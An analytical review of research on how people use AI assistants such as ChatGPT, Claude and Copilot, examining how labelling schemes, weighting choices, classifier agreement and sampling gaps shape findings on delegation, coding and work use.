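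In 41% of the sessions recorded in SWE-chat, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project, which the researchers call vibe coding. The share of these sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, though the contributors also changed, and the number of projects more than tripled between April and September.

Baumann and colleagues found that users in the Claude Code sessions pushed back at similar rates whether the agent had written all, some or none of the code. They did so after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% including interruptions. Users also kept only 59.4% of the code that agents produced.

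The label "pushed back" covers rejections and reports that something is broken, but also corrections in which the user supplies missing information, so it sounds more hostile than it is. If the baker sees the new payment page and says that regulars should be able to pay in cash, that counts as pushing back, even though Claude may have done exactly what she asked.

These developers aren't typical, since they chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool. The data also omit sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the agent's work, so they probably understate how often things go wrong.

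Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. If the baker's first request leaves something open, the agent will usually make a choice and carry on. She learns what it chose when she sees the result, then specifies what she wanted by correcting it. A broad opening request may therefore mean she hasn't made some decisions yet, rather than that she wants the agent to make them for her.

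## How much do the classification methods decide the results?

Classification methods can reverse a study's main finding when two categories are nearly the same size, or when a few heavy users produce most of the activity. Large differences, such as Claude being used much more for coding than ChatGPT, are much harder to reverse.

### People, conversations or tokens?

Johnston and colleagues measured the share of engineers' AI output tokens that came from Codex rather than ChatGPT at companies outside OpenAI. The share was 26.8% when they averaged the engineers' individual shares and 88.3% when they pooled all the engineers' tokens. For legal staff, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

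Ten invented engineers are enough to produce a gap like this:

| Engineer | Codex tokens | ChatGPT tokens | Codex share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest user | 196,000 | 4,000 | 98% |
| Second user | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| Third user | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Each of the other seven | 0 | 3,000 | 0% |

The ten engineers' Codex shares average (98 + 90 + 80) / 10 = 26.8%. But Codex produced 222,000 of the group's 251,000 tokens, a pooled share of 88.4%. The median engineer doesn't use Codex at all. If the heaviest user went on holiday, the pooled share would drop to 51% and the average to 19%, even though no one else had changed their habits.

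The pooled share would mislead a manager who wants to know how many of her engineers now work differently.

In the same paper, Johnston and colleagues average over users when they compare tasks across account types, but pool tokens when they break down usage by job title. The job-title breakdown therefore gives the most weight to people whose agents write the most, and its percentages aren't comparable with those in the account-type comparison.

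Even the direction of a trend can depend on whether a study measures all users together or each user separately. *Working with AI*, Microsoft's study of its Copilot assistant, found that use became more varied between January and September 2024. The number of user goals that made up 75% of activity rose from 20 to 28. But another analysis, which the study cites, found that individual users' tasks became less varied over the same period. Both can be true if new users kept bringing new kinds of task.

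Counting messages instead of conversations can similarly change the results. Suppose people have ten conversations with an assistant. Eight are quick questions with two messages each, and two are about code, with 12 messages each. Coding makes up 20% of the conversations but 60% of the messages (24 ÷ 40).

OpenAI presents its ChatGPT figures as shares of messages, but the sampling method that Chatterji and colleagues describe would put coding at 20% in this example. They drew one message from each sampled conversation and don't mention weighting by length, so a 12-message coding conversation would be no more likely to enter the sample than a quick question. But they also call the data a random sample of messages, which would put coding at 60%, so it isn't entirely clear which method they used.

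If the ChatGPT sample counts each conversation equally, its 4.2% share for programming is already comparable in this respect with Claude's 37% share for computing. Converting Claude's figure to a share of messages would then exaggerate the gap between the two assistants.

The ChatGPT results by occupation use another unit, the person. Chatterji and colleagues calculated each person's shares from up to six conversations, so someone who rarely uses ChatGPT counts as much as someone who uses it all day. This may be another reason work shares are higher in the occupation data than among all messages. If the heaviest users mostly chat about personal matters, they lower the work share of all messages much more than they lower the average across people.

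### Whose activity gets the label?

Suppose the baker asks Copilot why her card reader won't connect, and Copilot talks her through the fix. She is solving a computer problem, while Copilot is giving technical support. O\*NET has activities for both, so if a study allows only one label, one of the two goes unrecorded.

*Working with AI* labelled both sides of each conversation. It used about 100,000 randomly selected US conversations, plus another 100,000 in which the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The second set was used mainly to learn which activities people were happy with.

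For each conversation, GPT-4o described the user's goal and the assistant's action in the style of O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, then reworded each description four times. The researchers ranked the 332 activities by their similarity to these descriptions. GPT-4o then went through the whole ranked list in batches of 20, deciding whether each activity matched the user's goal and, separately, the assistant's action.

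The average conversation matched about three activities on the user's side and six on the assistant's. In 40% of conversations, the two sides had no activity in common.

The differences are largest for things a text-based assistant can't do. Purchasing goods or services was 118 times as common among users' goals as among Copilot's actions, and preparing food was 15 times as common. Training others to use equipment was 16 times as common among Copilot's actions as among users' goals. People would seem to have Copilot do their shopping if only users' goals were labeled, and Copilot's users would seem to be mostly trainers and customer service staff if only its actions were labeled.

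Part of the apparent difference between ChatGPT and Claude may also come from whose activity each company's labels describe. OpenAI's O\*NET instructions require evidence that the user is trying to do the activity, and they classify the message "french revolution causes" as a search for information. Anthropic's method would probably match the same message to a teacher's task. A student who sends it would therefore add to "getting information" on ChatGPT, where that is the largest activity at 19.3% of messages, but to "education" on Claude.

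Microsoft's *Working with AI* notes that OpenAI adopted its approach of classifying by work activities, and parts of the two companies' instructions are nearly identical. Any agreement between their results is therefore weaker support than agreement between methods developed separately.

Labelling both the user's goal and the assistant's action comes closer to measuring delegation. If a tenant asks for a translation of her letter, translating is both her goal and the assistant's action. If she asks what a clause means, her goal is to get information and the assistant's action is to explain. Conversations where the goal and the action have no activity in common therefore resemble consultation.

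We still can't conclude that 40% of Copilot use was consultation. Each side has several labels, so one loose match can create an overlap and one missed label can remove it.

The researchers also combined their labels into an "AI applicability score" for each occupation:

aᵢ = Σⱼ 1[fⱼ ≥ 0.0005] · cⱼ · sⱼ · wᵢⱼ

The first factor is 1 if activity *j* makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use and 0 otherwise. The other factors are how often Copilot completed the user's task (cⱼ), how often it showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity (sⱼ), and how important the activity is to occupation *i* (wᵢⱼ). The researchers calculated a score for each side and averaged the two. Interpreters and translators had the highest score, 0.49.

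Occupations in media and finance scored relatively higher on the tasks Copilot performs itself, which the researchers take as a sign that people in these jobs are more likely to delegate. Food preparation and serving scored relatively higher on the tasks Copilot helps users do. The researchers inferred these patterns from the content of conversations, because they didn't know what jobs Copilot's users had.

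The score's correlation with wages also depends on how occupations are weighted. It is only 0.13 when each occupation is weighted by its number of workers. When all occupations count equally, it is 0.17 for users' goals and 0.32 for Copilot's actions. The difference comes mainly from sales and office jobs, which have high scores, modest pay and millions of workers.

### One exchange under three schemes

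The patient writes, "My doctor says my hives are idiopathic. What should I ask at my next appointment?" The assistant explains the word and suggests six questions. She replies, "Put the questions on one page I can print," and it does. These are the labels she would probably get:

| Scheme | What it labels | Likely labels | Does it show that she delegated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, if it draws her first message | One message | Asking; health; not work | No |
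| OpenAI, if it draws her second message | One message | Doing; health; not work | Yes |
| Anthropic | The whole conversation | A health worker's task; learning or directive | Only if the label is directive |
| Microsoft | The user's goal and the assistant's action | Researching healthcare issues; training others on health topics | Not directly |

None of these labels is unreasonable. The patient wanted advice and then a document, and each scheme simplifies that differently.

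The wording of a request also affects how it is classified. If she had asked for a printable page of questions in a single message, OpenAI would have counted it as "doing." She would have wanted the same thing, but the data would no longer show that she asked for advice.

### How well do the labels match people's judgment?

People who label the same message often disagree, so no classifier can match all of them. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

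κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people each decide 1,000 times whether an activity fits a conversation. Each says yes 50 times, and in 22 cases both say yes. They must then both say no in 922 cases, so they agree 94.4% of the time. By chance they would agree 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of the time, which gives

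κ = (0.944 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.41

The two people agreed on 94.4% of cases, but each said no to more than half of the cases the other marked yes. If each had said yes half the time, the same rate of agreement would give a kappa of 0.89.

Microsoft's activity labels are close to the first case. On 100 conversations that the researchers set aside for testing, the average kappa was about 0.51 between two people and 0.40 between a person and the classifier, although raw agreement was well over 90%. The researchers say many of the disputed cases have no clear right answer. That's fair, but it also means small differences between similar activities are probably not meaningful.

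OpenAI tested its classifiers on public WildChat messages. The table shows how often people agreed with each other, and how often the classifier agreed with the most common answer among three people:

| Label | Messages | Kappa between two people | Kappa between classifier and most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 149 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 149 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
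| Topic, in seven groups | 149 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| O\*NET, 332 activities | 100 | 0.37 | – |
| O\*NET, 41 broad activities | 100 | 0.36 | – |
| Whether the user was satisfied | 149 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

(Only two people labelled the O\*NET activities, so there was no majority to compare with.)

Chatterji and colleagues write that their classifiers for work, intent and topic agree with people more than people agree with each other. This comparison favors the classifiers because they are compared with three people's combined answers, which removes some individual mistakes. The researchers also report that adding the classifier as another rater only slightly raises Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters. It rises from 0.66 to 0.68 for work, from 0.60 to 0.63 for intent and from 0.46 to 0.48 for topic. The classifiers seem to perform about as well as one more person would.

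Even that may be slightly generous. Because the earlier messages in a conversation can be long, the annotators also received a one-sentence summary, written by a language model, of what the user wanted. If the summary begins "User is asking for help", a person may lean towards the answer another model would give.

The results for O\*NET labels are also inconsistent. The table in OpenAI's paper gives a kappa of 0.37 between the two people, but the text gives 0.27. *Working with AI* correctly says that its own annotators agreed more, but it quotes the lower figure, which makes the difference look larger than it is.

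OpenAI's classifier chose "practical guidance" and "multimedia" more often than people did, and "seeking information", "technical help" and "self-expression" less often. The true shares of coding (part of "technical help") and companionship (part of "self-expression") on ChatGPT could therefore be somewhat higher than published. Chatterji and colleagues report agreement between the classifier and people only for the seven broad topics, so the accuracy of the 4.2% for programming and the 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection is unknown.

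Anthropic's evidence for its classifications is weaker. Handa and colleagues judged 86% of the detailed task labels acceptable, but that figure can't be compared with OpenAI's kappas, because a reviewer may accept a label that she wouldn't have picked from thousands of options.

Appel and colleagues give no agreement figure for the five interaction patterns. They checked newer measures against human ratings and revised or dropped those that did badly, but they don't describe then testing the measures on other conversations. OpenAI and Microsoft both kept separate test sets. Without a separate test set, a measure can look accurate partly because the researchers adjusted it to fit the examples they checked it against.

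Labels for success are the hardest to trust. Microsoft's classifier labeled the user's task as completed 86% of the time on average when people used Copilot for the activities in computer and mathematical jobs in 2024. Anthropic's classifier labeled 61% of software development requests to Claude as successful in November 2025. The two classifiers measured different things, and people probably brought Claude harder work, so the lower figure doesn't mean that coding models got worse. *Working with AI* cites a later check of Microsoft's completion classifier on WildChat, in which agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.25 between two people, and 0.29 and 0.12 between people and the classifier.

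### What errors do to a near-even split

Let *t* be the true share of conversations that are automated. The classifier labels a share *a* of these correctly, and wrongly labels a share *b* of the other conversations as automated. The published share is then

ta + (1 − t)b

If exactly half of conversations were automated, and the classifier missed 15% of those and wrongly counted 5% of the rest as automated, the published automated share would be 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 45%. That is the same as Anthropic's figure for November 2025. Readers would conclude that users work through the task with Claude in most conversations, when they hand it over in half.

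This classifier is right 90% of the time, but its errors fall mostly in one direction. If it had missed 10% of the automated conversations and wrongly counted 10% of the others as automated, the errors would have cancelled out and the published share would have been 50%.

A new labelling model can change the balance of errors. When two models labelled the same August 2025 conversations, their automation shares differed by four points. With a true split near 50%, the models need to disagree on only about one in twelve of the automated conversations to produce this gap (0.5 × 0.08 = 4 points). Borderline cases like the baker's three drafts of an email might be enough to explain it.

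An unchanged classifier is much better at tracking trends. If its error rates stay constant, the published change is (a − b) times the true change. In the example, a − b is 0.8, so a true rise of ten points would appear as eight. Constant errors make a real trend look smaller, but they don't create a trend where none exists.

This supports OpenAI's finding that the share of ChatGPT messages classified as "doing" fell by more than 11 points between July 2024 and late June 2025. The researchers labelled the whole period with the same model, so a change of model can't explain the fall. The error rates could still have changed if people began sending more of the messages that the model tends to mislabel, but they would have to change a lot to produce so large a fall.

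The finding that asking led doing over the whole period, by 49% to 40%, is less secure because the classifier and the annotators disagreed on about 15% of messages, or 23 of the 149. This estimate is based on the kappa of 0.74 and the chance agreement expected with shares like these, which is about 41% (0.49² + 0.40² + 0.11²).

If the classifier mislabeled "doing" messages as "asking" more often than the reverse, and the difference came to 4.5% of all messages, it could turn a tie into a nine-point lead for "asking". But in OpenAI's test, the classifier labeled slightly too many messages as "doing", so the true lead for "asking" may be larger than nine points. Chatterji and colleagues therefore argue that misclassification is unlikely to explain why "asking" is so common.

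But with only 23 disagreements, the standard error of the net bias is about √23 / 149, or three percentage points, so a bias of 4.5 points in the other direction is unlikely but possible. WildChat's users may also phrase requests differently from ChatGPT's. By late June 2025, asking led by 17 points, a lead that bias is very unlikely to explain.

### One label, several or none

Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot to translate a letter, and 40 of them also ask it to draft a reply. If a study labels each conversation only by its main task, here translation, drafting replies makes up 0% of use. If it counts a conversation with two tasks as half of each, drafting makes up 20%. If it counts every conversation that includes a task, drafting appears in 40%.

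Anthropic's task labels follow the first rule, and Microsoft's study uses the second. The choice may matter little for broad subjects, since only 9% of Claude.ai conversations contain more than one task.

Microsoft's average of three user goals per conversation doesn't contradict that 9%, because several O\*NET activities can describe a single request. OpenAI's researchers give the example of a short story, which could count as both developing artistic content and writing material for artistic purposes. The number of labels therefore depends on how much the categories overlap, as well as how much the user wanted.

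Studies also have to decide what to do with conversations that fit no category. According to Appel and colleagues, the share of Claude.ai conversations classified as neither automation nor augmentation fell from 3.9% in August 2025 to 3.0% in November. Augmentation rose by five percentage points over the same period, and up to a fifth of that rise could have come from the kinds of conversations that previously had no label.

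Leaving out the unlabelled conversations raises November's 52% and 45% slightly, to about 54% and 46%. The same choice probably explains why Anthropic has published two versions of its first split. The effect is larger for requests from software, where leaving out the 11% that fitted neither category in August 2025 raises automation from 77% to 87%.

OpenAI's "expressing" category works similarly. When those messages are excluded, "doing" fell from 50% of the remaining messages in July 2024 to 40% in late June 2025. That is a fall of about ten points, compared with more than 11 when they are included, so the growth of small talk explains little of the decline.

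### How common does a use have to be?

Estimating the share of a job that people use AI for requires a rule for when a task counts, and the result can depend almost entirely on that rule. *Working with AI* shows, using the same Copilot data, that almost no US workers have at least half of their work covered if an activity must make up 1% of use to count, but almost all do if 0.01% is enough.

The researchers argue that usage data therefore can't support absolute claims of this kind, including Anthropic's finding that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations. Comparisons between occupations are more robust, since the study's ranking of occupations stayed much the same across thresholds that differed a thousandfold.

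Anthropic has also found that its results can depend on which tasks it counts. Appel and colleagues estimate that Claude's current uses could raise US productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year over a decade, counting only tasks with at least 200 conversations in a sample of a million. The estimate rises to about five points if they include every task with at least 15 conversations.

The paper presents the 1.8 as replicating an earlier Anthropic estimate. But a footnote explains that the threshold was chosen because it reproduces that estimate, so the match isn't independent evidence.

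Counting tasks can also misrepresent a job, because some tasks take far more time than others. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appear in Claude's data, but one of them, entering data from source documents, takes up most of their time, and Claude usually succeeds at it. When Appel and colleagues weighted tasks by time and success, data entry became one of the most affected occupations. The same weighting lowered the estimated effect on microbiologists, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes up most of their time.

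### Which findings survive?

| Finding | Does it survive? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans aren't for work | Yes | The split was 73% to 27% in June 2025, and the work label had the best agreement |
| On ChatGPT, people delegate more at work than outside it | Yes | The gap is about 25 points |
| Doing lost share on ChatGPT between mid-2024 and mid-2025 | Yes | One model labelled the whole period, and the fall remains without expressing |
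| Coding is far more common on Claude than on ChatGPT | Yes, but its size is uncertain | The label sets differ too much for an exact ratio |
| Software hands tasks to Claude more often than people in chat do | Yes, but its size is uncertain | Each API record contains only one request |
| Most Claude.ai use is collaborative | No | Lopsided errors or a new labelling model could reverse it |
| Automation on Claude.ai is rising or falling | No | The changes are about as large as the gap between two labelling models |
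| Company engineers do most of their AI work in Codex | Only for tokens | The average engineer's share is 26.8% |
| A given share of occupations uses AI for a quarter of its tasks | No | The threshold largely decides the number |

Classification errors are very unlikely to explain why coding is more common on Claude than on ChatGPT. By the narrowest measure, code and technical work makes up about a sixth of Claude conversations, while programming makes up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. For the true shares to be equal, OpenAI's classifier would have to miss about three in four programming messages (4.2 ÷ 16.7 ≈ 0.25). The classifier does apply the "technical help" label too rarely, but errors that large would have been hard to miss even in a test of 149 messages.

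ChatGPT messages are labelled "doing" more often at work than elsewhere, and this gap is also too wide for ordinary classification errors to explain. If the true shares were equal, the classifier would have had to create a gap of about 25 points by over-labelling doing at work, under-labelling it elsewhere, or both. Some bias is plausible, since a curt request about a budget may look more like an order than one about a recipe. But OpenAI's classifier disagreed with people on only about 15% of messages, and some of those errors must have cancelled out.

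## Whom do the studies miss, and does independent evidence agree?

The company studies mostly miss people who use AI through an employer, and they contain nothing about people who don't use it. Independent evidence still supports many of their broad findings. People who donated their ChatGPT histories also use it mostly for personal matters, and they ask for information more often than they delegate. But a representative survey of American workers gives a very different list of the tasks AI helps with, largely because surveys and classifiers use O\*NET differently.

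### What the samples leave out

Because OpenAI Signals leaves out Codex and the enterprise and education products, OpenAI says it understates total use at work and in education. The main sample of the 2025 ChatGPT study had further gaps. This table gives the probable effect of each gap, though only the first row has OpenAI's support and the rest are guesses:

| Left out | Probable effect on the results |
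|---|---|
| Codex, enterprise and education products | Too little work, coursework and delegation |
| Users who gave their age as under 18 | Too little coursework |
| Users who opted out of model training | Too little confidential work |
| Deleted conversations | Too little on embarrassing or sensitive subjects |
| People who weren't logged in | Too few quick questions |

Leaving out business accounts makes delegation look rarer than it is, since people delegate more at work, but leaving out quick questions makes it look more common.

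Business accounts would have to be very active to change the main result. In late June 2025, 51.6% of consumer messages were asking and 34.6% were doing. Suppose business accounts have the same mix as consumers' work messages, 35% asking and 56% doing, and send *x* messages for every consumer message. Doing draws level with asking when

34.6 + 56x = 51.6 + 35x

which gives x ≈ 0.81. So business accounts would have to send about 81 messages for every 100 from consumers. That seems unlikely, given that hundreds of millions of people use the consumer plans. In output tokens, the missing accounts could matter much more, because Codex produces most of what organisational users generate.

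Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that Anthropic's first Economic Index paper also left out employer accounts, though both companies have since released some data on enterprise use. Anthropic's API figures include only requests sent to it directly, so they would miss companies that use Claude through another firm's cloud service. Software usually sends Claude whole tasks, so leaving out these requests probably makes automation look rarer than it is across all Claude use.

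Neither company's data cover people who use Google's Gemini or the AI built into search engines and messaging apps. Google matched Gemini use to O\*NET tasks in 2026, but Bick and colleagues couldn't compare it with the other companies' data because Google hasn't published the task-level figures.

### The companies' role

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the data, employ or pay most of the authors, and review the papers before publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote the January 2026 Economic Index report (Appel and colleagues). Both companies benefit if their assistants seem useful and don't seem to threaten jobs.

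The companies have still published some unwelcome figures. Anthropic reported that automation had overtaken augmentation in August 2025, and that fewer than half of its API records were successful. The companies' interests are easier to see in how they present results. OpenAI, for example, claimed that people are moving from asking to doing, but its post gave no trend data. Those interests may also affect which analyses the companies run or publish, but outsiders can't check that.

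Outside co-authors are one safeguard. David Deming, an economist at Harvard University, worked on OpenAI Signals with Chatterji and colleagues, and also on the 2025 study. Harvard's ethics board approved the 2025 study, but an ethics board checks that researchers treat people and their data properly, not that their conclusions are right.

Released data are probably a better safeguard. Bick and colleagues used public figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to argue that the companies' task labels can mislead. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) compared the occupational mix in the same companies' data with that of the US workforce. Outsiders can challenge a method this way, but they can't correct individual labels without access to the private messages.

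### What Claude users report

Anthropic launched the Economic Index Survey in April 2026. Of the roughly 9,700 respondents whose answers it linked to their usage, about 30% work in computer and mathematical occupations, and only 12% are women.

Anthropic asked respondents how much of their work AI could already do without any help. Their answers were higher than Anthropic's measure of how many tasks in their occupation people already do with Claude. Anthropic concludes that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for", but the question was about what AI *could* do. A translator might think AI could do most of her work and still do it herself. Anthropic also points out that not everyone in an occupation does every task, and that the survey mostly reached heavier AI users.

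The answers are also less dramatic than some of the coverage suggests, since only about 18% of respondents clearly said AI could handle more than half their work. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that about 33% chose the band from 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% chose 60% to 90%, and around 4% chose the top band. Together these groups make up about half of respondents, but someone who chose 30% to 60% may have meant only a third of their work.

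Women hand tasks over less often than men. After adjusting for occupation, Anthropic found that the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women, and the share that took place in Claude Code was 6.3 points lower. Women's lighter use of Claude Code could explain at most 6.3 points of the automation gap, and only if every Claude Code session were automated and no other session were. With a realistic difference between the products, it would explain much less.

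If half of the respondents were women, the average automated share would be about 2.8 points lower (0.38 × 7.3). Anthropic's main usage figures may be off by less, because women may be more common among Claude's users than among the respondents. On ChatGPT, people with typically feminine names make up over half of the users whose gender OpenAI can infer. Gender may therefore contribute a little to the differences in usage between the two assistants.

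People who automated more were more optimistic about how AI would affect their jobs over the next year. This was true of all six aspects of work Anthropic asked about, especially pay and the ability to find a new job. Delegating may bring benefits, but people who are enthusiastic about AI may also be more willing to delegate.

Anthropic tried to test for this kind of selection by controlling for how long people had used Claude, which it treats as a rough sign of enthusiasm. The results barely changed. But this is a weak test, because long-time users hand over tasks less often than newer ones. If they are also more enthusiastic, differences in tenure would make the link between automation and optimism look weaker, not stronger.

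In an earlier Anthropic survey, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), the people who reported the largest speedups were more concerned about losing jobs to AI. This weakens the claim that people worry less about AI the more it does for them. It doesn't contradict the newer result, though, since someone can work much faster with Claude without handing over whole tasks.

### How many people use AI at work?

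Population surveys include the people whom usage logs miss. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed American adults under 65 used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, up from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024. Usage studies therefore have no work conversations to count from more than half of these workers.

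The figures come from an online survey of about 5,000 people per wave, which the researchers weight to match the population. The survey isn't entirely separate from OpenAI's research, because Deming works on both, but this doesn't seem to have stopped him and his co-authors from criticising OpenAI's task labels at length.

In a May 2026 survey, 55% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI outside work, and 45% of workers used it for their jobs. The gap was wider in ChatGPT messages from June 2025, of which 73% were unrelated to work and 27% were for work. The two results are compatible because the survey counts each person once, however many messages they send, and covers every product, including those that employers provide.

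Other surveys give lower numbers because they use different samples or stricter definitions of AI use. When Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026, 28% said they used AI at least a few times a week, and 13% used it daily. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, when about 41% of workers were using it. Workers can use ChatGPT even if their employer hasn't adopted AI.

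### Do surveys and logs agree about tasks?

Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important O\*NET activities for their occupation, then asked which ones they do and which ones they regularly use generative AI for. Among workers who read documents to gather technical information, 61% used AI for it, the highest rate for any activity. The rates for preparing research reports and designing computer systems were nearly as high. Nobody reported using AI to drive trucks or collect biological specimens from patients.

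The researchers then compared the survey with the companies' logs, using O\*NET's 332 intermediate activities:

| Source | Correlation with the survey | Share of use in the ten most common activities |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | – | 22% |
| OpenAI | 0.11 | 53% |
| Anthropic | 0.34 | 46% |
| Microsoft | 0.10 | 61% |

The logs agree with one another only slightly better. OpenAI's and Anthropic's have a correlation of 0.38, and Anthropic's and Microsoft's just 0.08.

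For example, "Edit written materials or documents" makes up 15.1% of use in OpenAI's data but 0.1% in the survey. Lawyers often edit contracts, but O\*NET counts this as part of drafting legal documents, and only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list editing as an activity. A classifier given a contract and a request to tighten the wording, but not the user's job, will naturally label the task as editing.

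Bick and colleagues conclude that the classifiers put too many chats into generic categories. This is a strong objection to using the labels to work out which occupations use AI, as several economists have done. But the survey has too few generic categories. It doesn't offer the lawyer "editing" as an option, so it can't measure how common editing is. Earlier waves of the survey covered basic activities instead, and writing was the most common, which fits OpenAI's data.

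The low correlations also make the disagreement look broader than it is. One activity accounts for half the total squared difference between the survey and OpenAI's data, and over 60% in each of the other two comparisons. When the researchers compared rankings, which very large categories can't dominate, the correlations with the survey rose to between 0.35 and 0.57.

Even perfect labels wouldn't make the logs match the survey's adoption rates. Bick and colleagues write a task's share of chats as

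c = ωan / C

where ω is the task's share of all work, *a* is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, *n* is the number of chats they need each time, and *C* is the total number of chats. Suppose 60 people write business letters and ten write code, and half of each group uses ChatGPT. The letter writers send two messages each and the programmers send 12. Letters and code then each produce 60 messages, although six times as many people use ChatGPT for letters.

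Some of the disagreement between sources comes from how they link tasks to jobs. Bick and colleagues find that 72% of managers used generative AI for work in the second quarter of 2026, but management tasks are rare in Claude sessions.

Data entry shows the reverse. Appel and colleagues ranked it among the occupations Claude affects most, but only 27% of data entry workers in the survey said they use generative AI. Both findings could be right, because an employer's software might send invoices straight to Claude. That work would show up in API data, but the clerk who used to type in the invoices may not know about it. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that their survey captures only AI use that people are aware of.

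### What do public and donated conversations show?

By February 2025, outsiders had two large public datasets of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, although Axios wrote that month that only AI providers had a direct view of what people do with their tools. Each dataset started with roughly a million conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a website where people try out and compare models. WildChat has since grown, and the release used in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) runs from April 2023 to July 2025.

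Neither dataset is a good guide to ordinary use. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) argues that both skew towards technical users, because people had to choose an unusual website. The public datasets are now more useful for testing classifiers than for estimating what people ask for.

Donated histories contain what people typed into the ordinary product rather than into an unusual website. Early samples were small. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) covers 36 undergraduates at one American university, who averaged 45 sessions each. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 people for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that this study found substantial growth in questions about health and mental health.

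*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used a much larger sample of 2,626 Americans, who were paid to share their ChatGPT and Gemini histories from July to October 2025. The researchers, who work for a consultancy, split long chats by topic, producing about 395,000 conversations. Finance and health each made up between 10% and 11% of these. Neither subject is a separate category among OpenAI's seven broad topics.

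People who donate their chats may differ from those who refuse. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared users who did and didn't share their chats from Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters. The 237 donors had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves, but they used the service less intensively.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found almost no such difference among ChatGPT users. The researchers asked 767 people for records of their work on Prolific. The 425 who provided usable records had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, compared with 0.259 for the others. All 767 had already shared a ChatGPT history, so the comparison doesn't cover people who refuse to do that.

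Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study is the easiest to compare with OpenAI's. They collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people on Clickworker, a website for small paid online jobs, and labelled them with OpenAI's topics:

| Topic | Donated conversations, December 2022 to February 2026 | OpenAI's 2025 study, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.8% | About 29% |
| Seeking information | 22.0% | 24% |
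| Writing | 21.5% | 24% |
| Technical help | 8.5% | About 5% |

The figures are close partly because the researchers used OpenAI's categories and one of its models to apply them. But the users supplied the conversations themselves, so the match is some evidence that OpenAI's choice of sample didn't distort the broad mix of topics.

Work made up about 21% of the donated conversations and 27% of OpenAI's messages in June 2025, probably because the two studies cover different populations. Many of the donors are students or do casual online work, and the researchers think donors are less likely than the general population to have office jobs.

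When the researchers grouped the conversations without a fixed list of topics, they found differences between countries that don't show up under OpenAI's topics. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2%, and health was the largest in Brazil, at 9.2%. Current affairs was the second-largest group in Nigeria, at 7.0%.

Outsiders can also use the donated conversations to test whether people move from asking to doing. The doing share stayed roughly flat in three countries and rose only in Nigeria. The researchers also compared 449 people's first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months apart. Doing fell by 3.0 percentage points and asking by 10.6, while expressing rose by 13.7. This is good evidence that these users didn't shift towards delegating within ChatGPT, though they may have delegated more in other products.

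The fall in asking conflicts with OpenAI's 2025 study, in which asking gained share. The populations differ, but the labels are probably a large part of the explanation. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 35% of the conversations that the classifier had labelled expressing belonged there, although it had found 78% of those that did. By the end of the period, about a fifth of conversations had this label. If the error rates in the sample hold generally, the true share was nearer

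0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78 ≈ 9%

One of the researchers also read 400 conversations labelled "expressing" and found that nearly all contained a request. For example, a Nigerian user wrote about paying a large sum to an online seller who had stopped replying, then asked what to do. Much of the apparent fall in "asking" may therefore come from people who still ask for advice but now explain more of their situation first.
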